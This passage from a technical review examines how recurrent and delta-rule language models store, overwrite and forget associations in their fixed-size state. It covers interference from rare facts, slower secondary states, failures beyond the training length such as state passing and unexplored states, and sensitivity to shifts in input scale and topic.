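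Repeating one pair does much less damage than writing new ones. Suppose every later write repeats a pair whose key has a dot product of 0.09 with k. The first of these writes erases less than 1% of v and the rest change nothing, so after 100 repeats a query for k returns 0.99v plus 0.09 times the repeated value. Linear attention adds the repeated value again each time, so the same query returns v plus about 9 times that value.

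If the same r pairs with random keys keep recurring, the surviving share of v settles at about 1 − r/d on average, however long the text continues. With 20 such pairs and d = 128, this is 84%. A few words make up much of ordinary text, and most words appear rarely. If frequent words produced the same key-value pairs each time, a rare fact would lose little to them. It would lose much more to the many other rare items, because each of them writes in a new direction. A decay gate weakens this protection from repeated pairs, because it shrinks the fact even at tokens that only repeat what the state already contains.

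These figures assume one head, a query identical to the original key, no second mention of the fact, and writes at full strength. A trained model can retain more by using a small β for unimportant tokens. The expected share left after m writes is (1 − β/d)ᵐ, so with β = 0.05 it is 82% after 512 writes, compared with 2% at full strength. A model retains less if its keys use only some of the available directions. If all keys lay in a 32-dimensional subspace, 128 full writes would leave 2% of the old value instead of 37%.

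In *Constant-Memory Recall* (Larson, 2026), a small DeltaNet variant retained far more than the random-key estimate predicts. It learned to recall 32 new pairs per sequence with 99.95% accuracy, and recall remained nearly perfect when filler extended the text to 1,798 tokens. Even with 128-entry keys, 1,700 full writes at random keys would leave less than a hundred-thousandth of each pair. The model must therefore have learned to write filler weakly or in directions that barely affected the stored pairs. Its task was easier than a language model's because the filler contained no further pairs to remember.

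Learned decay can also waste capacity. In a larger copying test by Lindqvist and Orvieto, single layers had to reproduce 4,096 random tokens. DeltaNet got 90% right, Gated DeltaNet 88% and KDA only 49%, although their states were the same size. KDA had not learned to keep the decay factor close to 1 in many of its channels, so it repeatedly erased stored content.

### Rare facts in trained language models

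Lindqvist and Orvieto trained 340-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens and compared their losses on 16 million held-out tokens of ordinary text. They picked out pairs of adjacent tokens that were rare in the training corpus but had already occurred in the same context. A model is unlikely to have memorized such a pair in training, but it can predict the second token by recalling the earlier occurrence. They also examined individual rare tokens at their second occurrence in the context. The table gives the loss of each of two delta-rule models minus that of a transformer, in nats.

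| Tokens predicted | DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|
| All except repeated rare pairs | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Repeated rare pair, up to 511 tokens back | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Repeated rare pair, 512 or more tokens back | +0.46 | +0.33 |
| Second mention of a rare token, 512 or more back, after a different token | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Second mention of a rare token, 512 or more back, after the same token | +0.66 | +0.52 |

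DeltaNet and the transformer perform almost equally on most tokens, and only 1.7% of tokens are repeated rare pairs, so most of the difference doesn't show up in average loss. The gap is largest when the answer appeared only once, far back in the context, and the preceding token is an exact cue for it. A difference of 0.66 nats means DeltaNet typically gave the correct token about half the probability the transformer did.

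A shortage of space is probably not the cause of this result, even though the surviving-share formula predicts heavy losses after 512 tokens, because a single layer with the same state size could retrieve thousands of pairs after dedicated training. The copying ability of a full DeltaNet language model also depended on training. After ordinary pretraining, it predicted 56% of the tokens correctly when a 2,048-token passage was repeated, compared with 95.4% for the transformer. Further training on copying raised this to 99.8% on passages twice as long, but reduced accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%.

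Boesch and Wee (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, using a test that more closely resembles recalling a rare fact from a crowded text. Small models read four key-value pairs, then a stretch of distracting tokens, then a query for one of the four. Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 layers all scored about 2%, chance level, at every length from 64 to 256 tokens, while attention scored 100%. Gradual erasure would have produced better results at short lengths, and the Gated DeltaNet layer had recalled 32 pairs with 98% accuracy without distractors.

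Boesch and Wee suspected that the models had never learned to ignore the distractors because each sequence provided only one answer to learn from. Without changing the architecture, they varied the distance between the pairs and the query from near to far during training. Seven of ten training runs on 64-token sequences then scored above 80%, and several reached 100%. When the distance stayed fixed and each sequence contained more questions, only one run in ten succeeded. These results are preliminary and come from very small models trained on artificial sequences. Most of the runs used a version that reads in both directions. With a version that reads only forwards, varying the distance worked in five of ten runs.

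State size still matters when a context consists almost entirely of facts to remember. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) tested a delta-rule model that has a larger state than Gated DeltaNet because it spreads its writes over many separate slots. The model's accuracy at finding one of many stored items was 3% when the keys were long random identifiers and 30% when they were single letters, so similarity between keys caused much of the loss in accuracy. But full attention reached 95% on the most distinct keys, and Gated DeltaNet did worse than the slot-based model on every type of key.

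Direct evidence about rare facts is limited. The recall tests described here present competing pairs about equally often, and the comparison on ordinary text doesn't show how often the intervening text repeated itself. It is therefore untested whether a trained delta-rule model forgets less after seeing a few facts repeated hundreds of times than after seeing hundreds of different ones. An experimenter could test this by drawing the keys from a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common key occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on.

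### Keeping a second, slower state

The remedy that Oh and colleagues propose for their three-key example is to keep a running average of past states. Integral DeltaNet leaves the ordinary delta-rule state S as it is and adds a second matrix X of the same size. With single numbers as gates, the layer computes

Xₜ = λSₜ + (1 − λ)Xₜ₋₁
yₜ = γSₜqₜ + (1 − γ)Xₜqₜ

A small λ makes X change slowly, so X can retain an association that S has overwritten. The gate γ determines how much the answer relies on each matrix. In the example, S can return Yes for k₂ and k₃ while X still returns No for k₁, which brings the error rate to zero.

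This works only if γ depends on the query. If γ were the same for all three queries, γS + (1 − γ)X would be a single matrix and the error would again be at least 1/3. The extra state helps because the layer can weight the two memories differently for each query, but the slow weights have to learn when to favor the older one. This is difficult when a fact has changed, since X may still contain the outdated value.

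Oh and colleagues added the second state to KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2, using separate gates for each channel, and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In a test with several key-value pairs hidden in 4,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 35.6% for KDA and from 23.8% to 39.8% for Gated DeltaNet-2, while a transformer scored 77.0%. On six more realistic retrieval tasks, average accuracy rose from 35.4% to 37.3% for KDA and from 32.3% to 34.5% for Gated DeltaNet-2, compared with 45.6% for the transformer. Some results got worse, and KDA took about 40% longer to generate each token with the second state than without it. Doubling the state may itself explain some of the improvement, since recall in other tests grew with state size.

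### Capacity, binding and selectivity

*Double-Take* separates three things that a memory needs: room for enough associations, the ability to link information from different positions, and a way to favour important content. It changes one at a time in a LaCT-type memory whose heads have 32-entry keys. With LaCT's single write per block, recall fell to 60% when the memory held two associations. Using five smaller writes, without LaCT's rescaling of the weights after each one, gave 99% recall with 16 associations and 93% with 32.

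Extra steps can help LaCT because its memory is nonlinear. With a plain matrix and the dot-product loss, they would only scale up what the matrix stores, including the noise. Orthogonalizing the updates also reduces the squared noise about fourfold when keys overlap only weakly. Leaving out the rescaling then helps preserve what earlier blocks wrote.

Even with the larger capacity, the model's recall stayed at chance (10%) when a key and its value occurred at different positions. Adding a short convolution over three neighbouring tokens raised recall to 92%. Boesch and Wee saw a similar effect in a Gated DeltaNet layer, where a four-token convolution raised recall of 32 pairs from 52% to 98%. The gap was smaller after they tuned the learning rate, with recall at 87% without the convolution and 99.9% with it.

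To make the memory selective, the model stores the difference between the average content of the 512 positions before a token and the 512 after it. This difference is close to zero where the text stays the same and large where it changes. The full model was trained on DNA, and the test compared how strongly a distant prediction was affected by a disturbance at a boundary between folded regions of a chromosome and by one at a random place. The new method of writing to memory raised the ratio of the two effects slightly, from 1.06 to 1.15.

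A change in the surrounding sequence is also an imperfect sign of importance. On a task that depended on the identity of one distant element, the model ranked a true match above a false one in 63% of cases, while HyenaDNA, a convolutional model, did so in 72%. An ordinary language model couldn't use this write operation, because it would have to read the next 512 tokens before predicting them.

### Training a model to keep what it will need

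If ordinary training does too little to reward retaining rare facts, changing the training may help without changing the state. Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two such changes during the last fifth of training. They copied some sentences to later points in the same context and gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with the full context than with 512 tokens or fewer. Together, the changes raised average accuracy across four recurrent models by 18.5 percentage points at extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 points at answering questions. The changes also removed the gap in loss on distant rare pairs relative to a transformer with standard training, but average perplexity on two language-modelling tests rose by 2.0.

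In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) train the model to answer questions about facts it read much earlier. Their texts describe events in TextWorld, a program that generates simple adventure games and keeps an exact record of where every object is. Half of the delayed questions test retention, so the answer must stay true from the first mention until the question. The other half test revision, so an earlier answer must have changed, and the delay starts after the last change. At least 4,096 tokens and 16 changes to the game world separate the evidence from the question. For DeltaNet, the median delay was about 10,000 tokens.

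The model answers each question on a separate copy of its state, which the program then discards, so the question and answer don't affect the rest of the story. Training adds the loss on the answer to the ordinary next-token loss and backpropagates it through all the intervening state updates. Only the slow weights are trained, and the model uses its normal update rule after training.

Kim and Kothari compared further training of existing models on the game text alone with training that also included the questions. They tested the models on BABILong, where models answer questions about simple stories hidden in long, distracting text, and on the parts of RULER that require finding a single item. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

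| Model and test | Before further training | Game text only | With delayed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, BABILong | 21.5 | 25.6 | 31.1 |
| LaCT, RULER | 85.2 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| DeltaNet, BABILong | 18.7 | 21.2 | 22.5 |
| DeltaNet, RULER | 80.4 | 80.2 | 83.5 |

RWKV-7 also improved, from 22.6% to 27.2% on BABILong and from 68.8% to 75.8% on RULER, but with different training settings and test sets.

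DeltaNet's 1.3-point gain on BABILong is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 2.8 points. Scores rose mainly on longer texts and fell at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, accuracy doubled from 4.8% to 9.6% (from 24 to 48 correct answers out of 500), but the model still failed about nine questions in ten, so it can't be relied on to remember facts over that distance. In additional RULER tests on 4,000-token texts, scores rose from 8.0% to 22.4% for tracking variables but fell from 20.0% to 14.5% for retrieving several values for one key.

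The experiment does not establish that the delay caused the improvement. To isolate its effect, Kim and Kothari would have to compare asking the same questions immediately after the evidence with asking them thousands of tokens later. Their main comparison does not do this, and they report mixed results from their other experiments on timing. Training on questions of any kind also teaches a model how to phrase an answer and when to stop, which could raise both scores without improving its memory. Kim and Kothari trained each version only once, and their scores do not separate keeping old facts from replacing those that had changed, so a model could have improved only at keeping old facts.

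## Contexts longer than those seen in training

Recurrent models can process a text of any length, but many start to predict badly when the text is much longer than those used in training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, hid a five-digit passkey in repetitive filler and asked Mamba-2 models to repeat it. All but the smallest model did so almost perfectly in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but rarely or never in texts of more than 16,000. In these longer texts, the models failed even when the passkey came shortly before the question.

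Limited capacity can't easily explain this. The filler repeats the same few sentences, so a text of 16,000 tokens contains little more to remember than one of 8,000. Mamba-2's decay also weakens old content more than recent content, so a crowded state should lose the early tokens first. A more likely cause is that after so many tokens the state takes on values that the slow weights were not trained to process.

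### How the state changes with position

Suppose we run a model on many texts and record its state after t tokens of each. These states are a sample from the state distribution at position t. Every state is zero at the start of a text. Training on texts of T tokens exposes the model only to the distributions up to position T.

How much the later distributions differ depends on the decay gate. If a layer of the Mamba-2 type adds a random matrix of length one at each token and multiplies its old state by α, the squared length of the state after t tokens averages

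(1 − α²ᵗ)/(1 − α²)

With α = 0.99, the state reaches a length of about 7 within a few hundred tokens and then stops growing, so states at 100,000 tokens look like those at 1,000. With α = 0.9999, its length is 41 after 2,048 tokens, 63 after 8,192 and eventually 71. Training on texts of 2,048 tokens would never expose a model to the larger states.

Trained models show a similar drift. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) found that the standard deviation of the state in a public 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. A few heads caused most of the change. Chen and colleagues likewise traced the growth to a few outlier channels.

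Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measure the effect on predictions using position-wise perplexity, the exponential of the average loss at position t over many texts. They say a model generalizes to length T if its perplexity, after reaching its lowest value within the training length, never rises above that value through position T. This is a strict standard, since a model whose perplexity falls to 10.0 and then settles at 10.1 would fail it.

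### Too little forgetting or too few states

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a state that is too large relative to the length of the training texts. A model with such a state can keep nearly everything it reads and still predict well, so training does not reward forgetting. On a longer text, the retained content builds up until it interferes each time the model reads from the state. In one layer of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, three of the first eight heads kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens.

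They also made trained models forget more, without retraining them. One method multiplied every decay gate by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. Another subtracted what remained of the state from r tokens earlier, leaving only the contribution of the last r tokens. Both reduced the rise in loss on long texts, but the weaker writes worsened predictions on short texts.

If this explanation is right, larger states need longer training texts. Chen and colleagues trained Mamba-2 models with different state sizes and text lengths, then ran them on prompts of a million tokens. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss on these prompts never exceeded twice the highest loss within the training length. The training length needed to meet this criterion rose linearly with state size, by about 5,200 tokens for each million numbers in the state. For the 370-million-parameter model, whose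 state has 12.9 million numbers, the fitted line gives about 62,000 tokens. The line fits the data very closely but is based on only five model sizes.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu instead propose the unexplored states hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model trained on short texts encounters only some of the states it can reach, and with enough training it overfits to those. It then performs poorly in any other state, regardless of the state's size.

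Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Both groups found that larger models need longer training texts and that the failure develops late in training. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on 512-token texts, its passkey retrieval improved within that length and got worse beyond it as training went on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 on 1,024-token texts, and it failed to generalize only after training on more than 7.5 times as much text as the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends for its size. Subtracting old content doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because it removes interference and also returns the state to the range covered by short training texts.

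The accounts imply different remedies. If a model learns to forget only when training overloads its state, the training texts have to be long. If it just needs practice with the states that long texts produce, it can train on short texts that start from those states.

### Measuring dependence on the beginning

Before testing this, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu looked at which tokens influence a failing model. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, compares the model's prediction after a full text with its prediction after the same text without the first t tokens:

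EffRem(t) = ½ Σ |q(w | x₀ … x_T) − q(w | xₜ … x_T)|, summed over all tokens w in the vocabulary

If only two tokens were possible and the deletion changed their probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the measure would be 0.3. A value of 0 means the deleted tokens had no influence, and 1 is the maximum.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu evaluated models at four times their training length (position 8,192 for Mamba models and 2,048 for gated linear attention). In models that failed to generalize, deleting only the earliest tokens changed the prediction considerably, although the opening words of ordinary text should rarely affect a prediction thousands of tokens later. The effect was clear in the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The researchers conclude that such models overfit to the states that arise early in a text, soon after the state starts from zero.

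A high value is not always a fault, since the first page may contain a fact necessary for the prediction. The measure doesn't show whether the first page's influence improves the prediction.

### Starting from a state that is not empty

To test their hypothesis, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training public Mamba-2 models on short texts but changed the initial state. They compared four interventions, each applied for 100 more training steps, or about 0.02% of the original training.

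| Intervention | Initial state in training | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | independent random numbers with a fixed variance | slight improvement | no repair | no repair |
| Fitted noise | random numbers with the mean and variance of final states in each head | large improvement | large improvement | no repair |
| State passing | the final state of an unrelated text | repaired | repaired | repaired |
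| Truncated backpropagation | the final state of the previous chunk of the same text | repaired | repaired | repaired |

"Repaired" here means the models generalized to 32,000 tokens. Fitted noise reproduces the typical size of a head's entries but not the relations between them, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect these relations matter more in larger models. State passing preserves the relations because it uses real states. It also resets the state to zero in 10% of cases, so that the model still works at the start of a text.

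Truncated backpropagation carries the state forward through a long text but stops the gradient at each chunk boundary. It did about as well as state passing, which suggests that the states themselves mattered more than whether they came from the same text.

State passing also trains the model on states built up over more than 2,048 tokens, because an inherited state may itself have started from an inherited one. With a 10% chance of a reset for each text, these chains average ten texts, or about 20,000 tokens. After 500 steps of state passing, roughly 0.1% of the original training, Mamba-2 models trained on 2,048-token texts generalized to 128,000 tokens. The method also worked on gated linear attention, RWKV-6 and, with 1,000 steps, the original Mamba.

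These results count against the claim that training texts must grow with the state, but forgetting may still matter. After state passing, the earliest tokens had less influence, and the state distribution hardly changed beyond position 2,048. In a layer that only decays and adds, the distribution stays steady only if old content disappears about as fast as new content arrives. State passing therefore seems to teach the model the forgetting that Chen and colleagues found missing. The repaired 130-million-parameter model had a larger state than the original at almost every position, so a large state was not in itself the problem.

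Chen and colleagues' results still conflict with those of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu. Chen and colleagues by default carried the state across 12 training sequences, as truncated backpropagation does, and still found that larger states needed longer training texts. They tested on about 1 million tokens, eight times the 128,000 that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used, which may explain the difference. The two groups also report different training lengths for the public Mamba-2 models, with Chen and colleagues giving 8,000 tokens and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu giving 2,048.

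### Flat perplexity and distant facts

A model can have flat perplexity over 128,000 tokens without using anything from the distant past. If it was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens and based each prediction on only the last 2,048, it would in effect never read a text longer than those in training. Chen and colleagues produced this behaviour by design when they removed old content from the state.

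Average loss gives very little weight to distant facts, as it does to rare ones. Suppose a 128,000-token text ends by repeating a five-digit passkey from much earlier, and the model guesses each digit at random. This adds about 11.5 nats to the total loss, or 0.00009 nats per token. Position-wise perplexity would show the failure only if many of the test texts required recalling a distant fact at the same position.

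Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore added three tests of longer dependencies. On one of them, BABILong, state passing and truncated backpropagation improved the performance of a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2, both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning. Performance remained reasonable up to 256,000 tokens.

For passkey retrieval, models were fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on 2,048-token texts. The initial state was fitted noise, because the final state of a passkey text comes right after the answer and would be an unusual starting point. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adding the noise at least doubled the length at which the models succeeded, and the 780-million-parameter model retrieved every passkey at 256,000 tokens. But fine-tuning on this task can teach a model to ignore one kind of filler, which is much easier than deciding what to keep from an ordinary book.

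Copying leaves less room for such shortcuts. Small Mamba-2 models trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens were tested on sequences of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 0.27 to 0.47 (± 0.11, either a standard deviation or a standard error). Exposure to late states therefore did not give the models reliable memory over the longer distance.

The training signal may be part of the reason. State passing and truncated backpropagation both cut the gradient between sequences, so the model can't learn from an error in one sequence what it should have stored in an earlier one. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) tests the effect of cutting the gradient on a recall task with 1,024-token sequences. A model trained with the full gradient reached 96.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 0.6% when the gradient was cut every 128 tokens, even though the state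 still passed forward as usual. The model trained this way processed the same sequences but did not learn to store their contents for later use.

Jiang's remedy rescales the gradient as it travels back through the state, so that it neither shrinks nor grows too much. In one test, Gated DeltaNet models trained on 1,024-token sequences had to retain a table of rules from the start of a sequence and keep applying it. The method raised their accuracy by an average of 6.6 percentage points at lengths from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It also lowered the loss of recurrent language models trained on 4,000-token texts in all 14 combinations of dataset and longer length. The gains were several times larger on tokens labelled as important. Tests that removed earlier context from held-out long texts supported the view that the models used that context better. The method doesn't change the initial states,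 so training on a wider range of them can't be the direct cause of the gains.

### Length tests of delta-rule models

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested Mamba, Mamba-2, gated linear attention and RWKV-6, none of which uses the delta rule. Chen and colleagues excluded Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 from their study. In principle, the delta rule could avoid part of the problem because overwriting limits the state's size even without decay. If keys and values are random unit vectors and keys have d entries, each write with strength β = 1 removes on average 1/d of the state's squared norm and adds 1, so the squared norm levels off at d. For d = 128, it reaches 98% of this limit within 512 tokens, but with β = 0.01 it reaches only 27% of the corresponding limit after 2,048 tokens. A layer that writes weakly could therefore enter states not seen in training soon after the context exceeds its training length.

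Perplexity tests at moderate lengths are fairly encouraging. On six datasets with texts of up to 20,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet had the lowest overall perplexity among the recurrent models, though they call the results on length mixed. Oh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 4,000-token texts and found that adding their second, slower state to Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 lowered perplexity on all six datasets at every longer length they tested. These comparisons do not establish that any model's perplexity stays flat as texts get longer, or that the models use distant facts.

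In retrieval tests, Gated DeltaNet can retain too little, the opposite of the problem Chen and colleagues found in Mamba-2. In *SpectralShift*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted the directions of the state that keep at least 37% of their content between a hidden fact and the question about it. Over about 6,500 tokens, a pure Gated DeltaNet had 1,036 such directions across its heads and scored 8.6% on retrieval. When they changed the weights that compute the decay gates, the count rose to 1,308 and the score to 32.9%. Over about 26,000 tokens, the same kind of change raised the count from 984 to 1,109 and the score from 10.1% to 30.5%. More of the fact's key also lay in the lasting directions after the change, so both the number of these directions and the model's use of them may have contributed to the higher scores.

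This model forgot useful content too quickly, whereas Mamba-2 kept too much. Adding forgetting could therefore fix perplexity but make retrieval worse. Training on longer texts did not solve the problem either. After Liu and colleagues extended the training length of a pure Gated DeltaNet from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, it scored 6.4% on a test of retrieving one hidden item, or 10.6% with their adjustment to the decay gates.

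Decay can still help a delta-rule model over longer gaps. In artificial tests from *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026), with up to 100 noise items between relevant ones, Gated DeltaNet kept higher accuracy than DeltaNet, and Mamba-2's accuracy fell most steeply. The paper attributes Gated DeltaNet's result to the delta rule, but DeltaNet also uses that rule and did only moderately well. The combination of the delta rule and a decay gate is a more plausible explanation.

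In the most extreme test, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SANE*, fine-tuned an RWKV-7 model with 400 million parameters on texts of up to 4,096 tokens and ran it on a stream of mathematical text. Its average perplexity rose to about 175 after 10 million tokens. On a second, mixed stream, the norm of the state passed 10¹⁹ near 20 million tokens, and the calculation overflowed. As in Mamba-2, the growth began in a few parts of the state while most of it stayed small.

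Adding writes alone would not produce such growth unless the written values were enormous, because 20 million writes of length one add up to a length of at most 20 million. The transition matrices must have amplified old content. RWKV-7 allows this because its separate strength for each channel can have the same effect as the erase gate in Gated DeltaNet-2. The transitions in DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention cannot amplify the state when keys have length one, so these models may still drift into unfamiliar states, but their states should not grow in this way.

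Lin and colleagues limited the growth by compressing large entries of the state after every 16 tokens. With a moderate limit, the model solved 43.5% of mathematics problems without a prefix and 33.5% after a 100-million-token prefix. With a looser limit, accuracy fell from 44.2% without the prefix to 0.03% with it, although perplexity rose only somewhat and stayed bounded. The problems did not depend on the prefix, so a model's perplexity can stay bounded over a long context even when the model can no longer do an unrelated task.

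The closest test of the unexplored states hypothesis on DeltaNet uses tables instead of text. In *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026) trained small models to classify new rows after reading up to 1,000 labelled ones. DeltaNet did better than the other fixed-state layers at this length but deteriorated once the number of rows exceeded two to four times that length. They ruled out lack of capacity using a hidden-state oracle and found that the state drifted in the deeper layers, as expected under the hypothesis, but state passing did not solve the problem.

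DeltaNet's write strengths (β) had also adapted to the training length. Reducing them over time stabilized the model, which makes sense for a table whose rows all follow the same pattern, because a new row should change the estimate much less after 10,000 rows than after ten. But when a text revises its facts, a language model needs strong writes late as well as early, so the same schedule could prevent it from learning what has changed. Unfamiliar states therefore seem to be a problem for the delta rule too, but this experiment casts doubt on whether state passing is a general solution. The most direct test would be to apply state passing to a delta-rule language model trained on ordinary text.

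Even when a model's state resembles those seen in training, an error in it can persist. A delta-rule layer multiplies the old state by a matrix that depends only on the current input, so it applies the same transformation to errors and valid content. In a test from *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), the median error fell only to 44% of its original size in a delta-rule model, while models whose transitions depend on the state reduced it by several orders of magnitude. On tasks that involve tracking a changing situation step by step, such errors can eventually make different situations indistinguishable to the model.

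*Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) reports that a delta-rule memory recalled one hidden item with 97% accuracy at four times the training length, but its accuracy at that length fell to zero with several items. This is weak evidence about language models, because the models had only 0.2 to 0.5 million parameters, read single bytes and mostly searched for artificial items in random words. The main results come from two training runs, and the single author changed the design over ten rounds.

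The failure persisted after Fountzoulas replaced the delta-rule memory with one that uses fixed keys. Tested alone and without training, the new memory recalled about 90% of items at 512, 2,048 and 4,096 bytes, so the problems lay in the parts around it. A write gate that depended on the rest of the network fell from 0.49 to 0.11 at the hidden items when the text became four times as long. Rescaling retrieved vectors to a fixed length amplified noise, and outputs from the rest of the network outweighed correct answers from the memory. After Fountzoulas fixed the gate and the rescaling and trained on texts of varying length, recall was about 81% at both 512 and 2,048 bytes. Fountzoulas did not apply this combination of changes to the delta-rule version, so its zero score does not show that the update rule caused the failure.

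## Changes of topic, domain and input distribution

A text can differ from the training data even if it is short and contains few facts. When a model trained on web pages reads a nineteenth-century novel, the domain is new from the first token. The state starts at zero, so it holds no old associations, but the slow weights have to compute useful keys, values and gates for unfamiliar prose. When an input switches from a contract to computer code halfway through, the state is full of associations from the contract as the code begins. The vectors that enter a layer can also change. If they become larger than in training, or vary in different directions, the layer may produce wrong outputs even if the topic stays the same, because its slow weights still compensate for the old statistics. One can work out this last case exactly for linear attention.

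### Inputs on an unfamiliar scale

The analysis is older than most delta-rule language models. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, studied a single linear attention layer that has to infer a rule from examples. Each prompt contains M examples, which pair an input vector xᵢ with a target yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ. The vector w is new for every prompt. The layer stores the examples, with inputs as keys and targets as values, and then predicts the target for a query q:

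ŷ = [(1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ] A q

The part in brackets is linear attention's state divided by the number of examples, and A is a matrix of slow weights. In a long prompt, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ approaches the covariance matrix C, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The averaged state therefore approaches wᵀC, and A has to cancel C to give the right answer, wᵀq. Zhang and colleagues prove that outer training, from suitable starting weights, leads to

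A = (C + C/N + (tr C/N) I)⁻¹

where N is the number of examples in each training prompt and tr C is the sum of the variances of the input's entries. For long training prompts, this is close to C⁻¹. But it is the inverse of the covariance in training, and it stays fixed during inference.

Suppose each input is a single number with an average square of 1, and the rule in the current prompt is y = 3x. After training on long prompts, A is about 1. The averaged state is 3, so the model correctly predicts 3 for a query of 1. If every input doubles, the targets double too, so each product yx becomes four times as large and the averaged state rises to 12. The model then predicts 24 for a query of 2, although the right answer is 6. In general, if the inputs are scaled by c, the prediction is c² times the right answer. More examples don't correct the error, because they only bring the state closer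 to 12.

Short training prompts reduce this error but introduce another. With 20-entry inputs, identity covariance and 40 examples per training prompt, A is 0.66 times the identity matrix. The prediction is on average 2.6 times the true value when the inputs double, and 0.66 times the true value when they don't.

Ordinary least squares avoids the problem because it estimates the covariance from the prompt. In the one-number example, it divides 12 by the average square of the new inputs, which is 4, and recovers 3. MesaNet's second matrix records the keys for the same purpose, so a MesaNet layer should also adjust to the new scale if its penalty on large entries is small.

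The layer is fragile when the inputs of the examples change, but Zhang and colleagues found it more robust to two other kinds of shift. In a task shift, the relation between inputs and targets is unlike any in training, for instance because the targets are noisy or the relation is curved. The layer still predicts about as well as the best linear rule for that prompt, if the prompts in training and testing are long enough. In a query shift, only the query comes from a new distribution. This does little harm when the prompt is long, because the state then approximates the rule in every direction. With few examples, the layer predicts zero for any query at right angles to all of them.

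Training on varied inputs does not correct the errors of a single-layer model. Zhang and colleagues drew a new variance for every input entry in every prompt, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For an entry with variance λ, a correction factor a makes the prediction aλ times the true value, so training minimizes the average of λ(aλ − 1)². The best factor is the average of λ² divided by the average of λ³, which is 2/6, or one third. Prompts with large variances affect this factor most because their errors are largest. With this factor, the prediction is correct only for λ = 3 and too small for the 95% of entries with lower variance.

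Larger models did better. Zhang and colleagues also trained full-attention models with the GPT-2 architecture, on inputs with either fixed or varied covariance. The models trained on fixed covariance handled moderate variation but failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on varied covariance helped, but those models still did worse than least squares at nine times the variance.

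Delta-rule layers normally rescale each key to a fixed length, so doubling every input leaves the keys unchanged. Keys can still point in some directions more often than in training. Suppose two keys at right angles both have the value 1 and were equally common in training, but the first makes up 90% of the keys in the new text. The averaged state of linear attention is then (0.9, 0.1), and a correction factor of 2, which is right for equal frequencies, turns this into (1.8, 0.2) instead of (1, 1). Over 40 tokens, the delta rule with β = 0.5 writes the first key 36 times and the second four times, and returns 1.00 and 0.94. It learns the rarer direction more slowly, but each write subtracts what the state already returns for that key, so the error keeps shrinking instead of settling at a wrong value. This advantage is limited to reading and writing the state, so the delta rule will still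 store the wrong associations if unfamiliar text leads the slow weights to compute bad keys.

### What a decay gate gains and loses at a topic change

Plain linear attention keeps old associations after a topic change, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues note, while a decay gate gradually clears them. Suppose a layer reads 4,000 tokens on one topic and then moves to another, and every write is the same size. The table shows how much of the state's total weight still comes from the old topic.

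| Decay gate | After 100 tokens of the new topic | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98% | 80% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% |

The faster decay also limits how much of the new topic the layer can use. With a constant gate of 0.99, the weights of all past tokens add up to at most 100, the equivalent of 100 full-strength writes. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) analyses this tradeoff for state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. Without decay, one relevant token competes with every other token in the context, so some decay is necessary for retrieval from long texts. But stronger decay shortens the effective context and makes the model rely on nearby tokens.

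Channels that decay at different rates offer a compromise. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a layer without the delta rule whose channels start training with decay factors from about 0.78 to 0.999. At those rates, an old topic falls to 1% of its strength after 19 tokens in the fastest channels and after about 4,600 in the slowest, though training then changes the rates. However, *Muir* (2026) points out that decay scales everything in a channel together, so it cannot erase one association without weakening the others stored there.

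A trained gate can vary with the token, so it can clear the state only when the topic changes. This works if the slow weights can detect the change and nothing from the old topic is needed later. But a system prompt, a user's name or a definition on the first page can remain relevant through many changes of topic.

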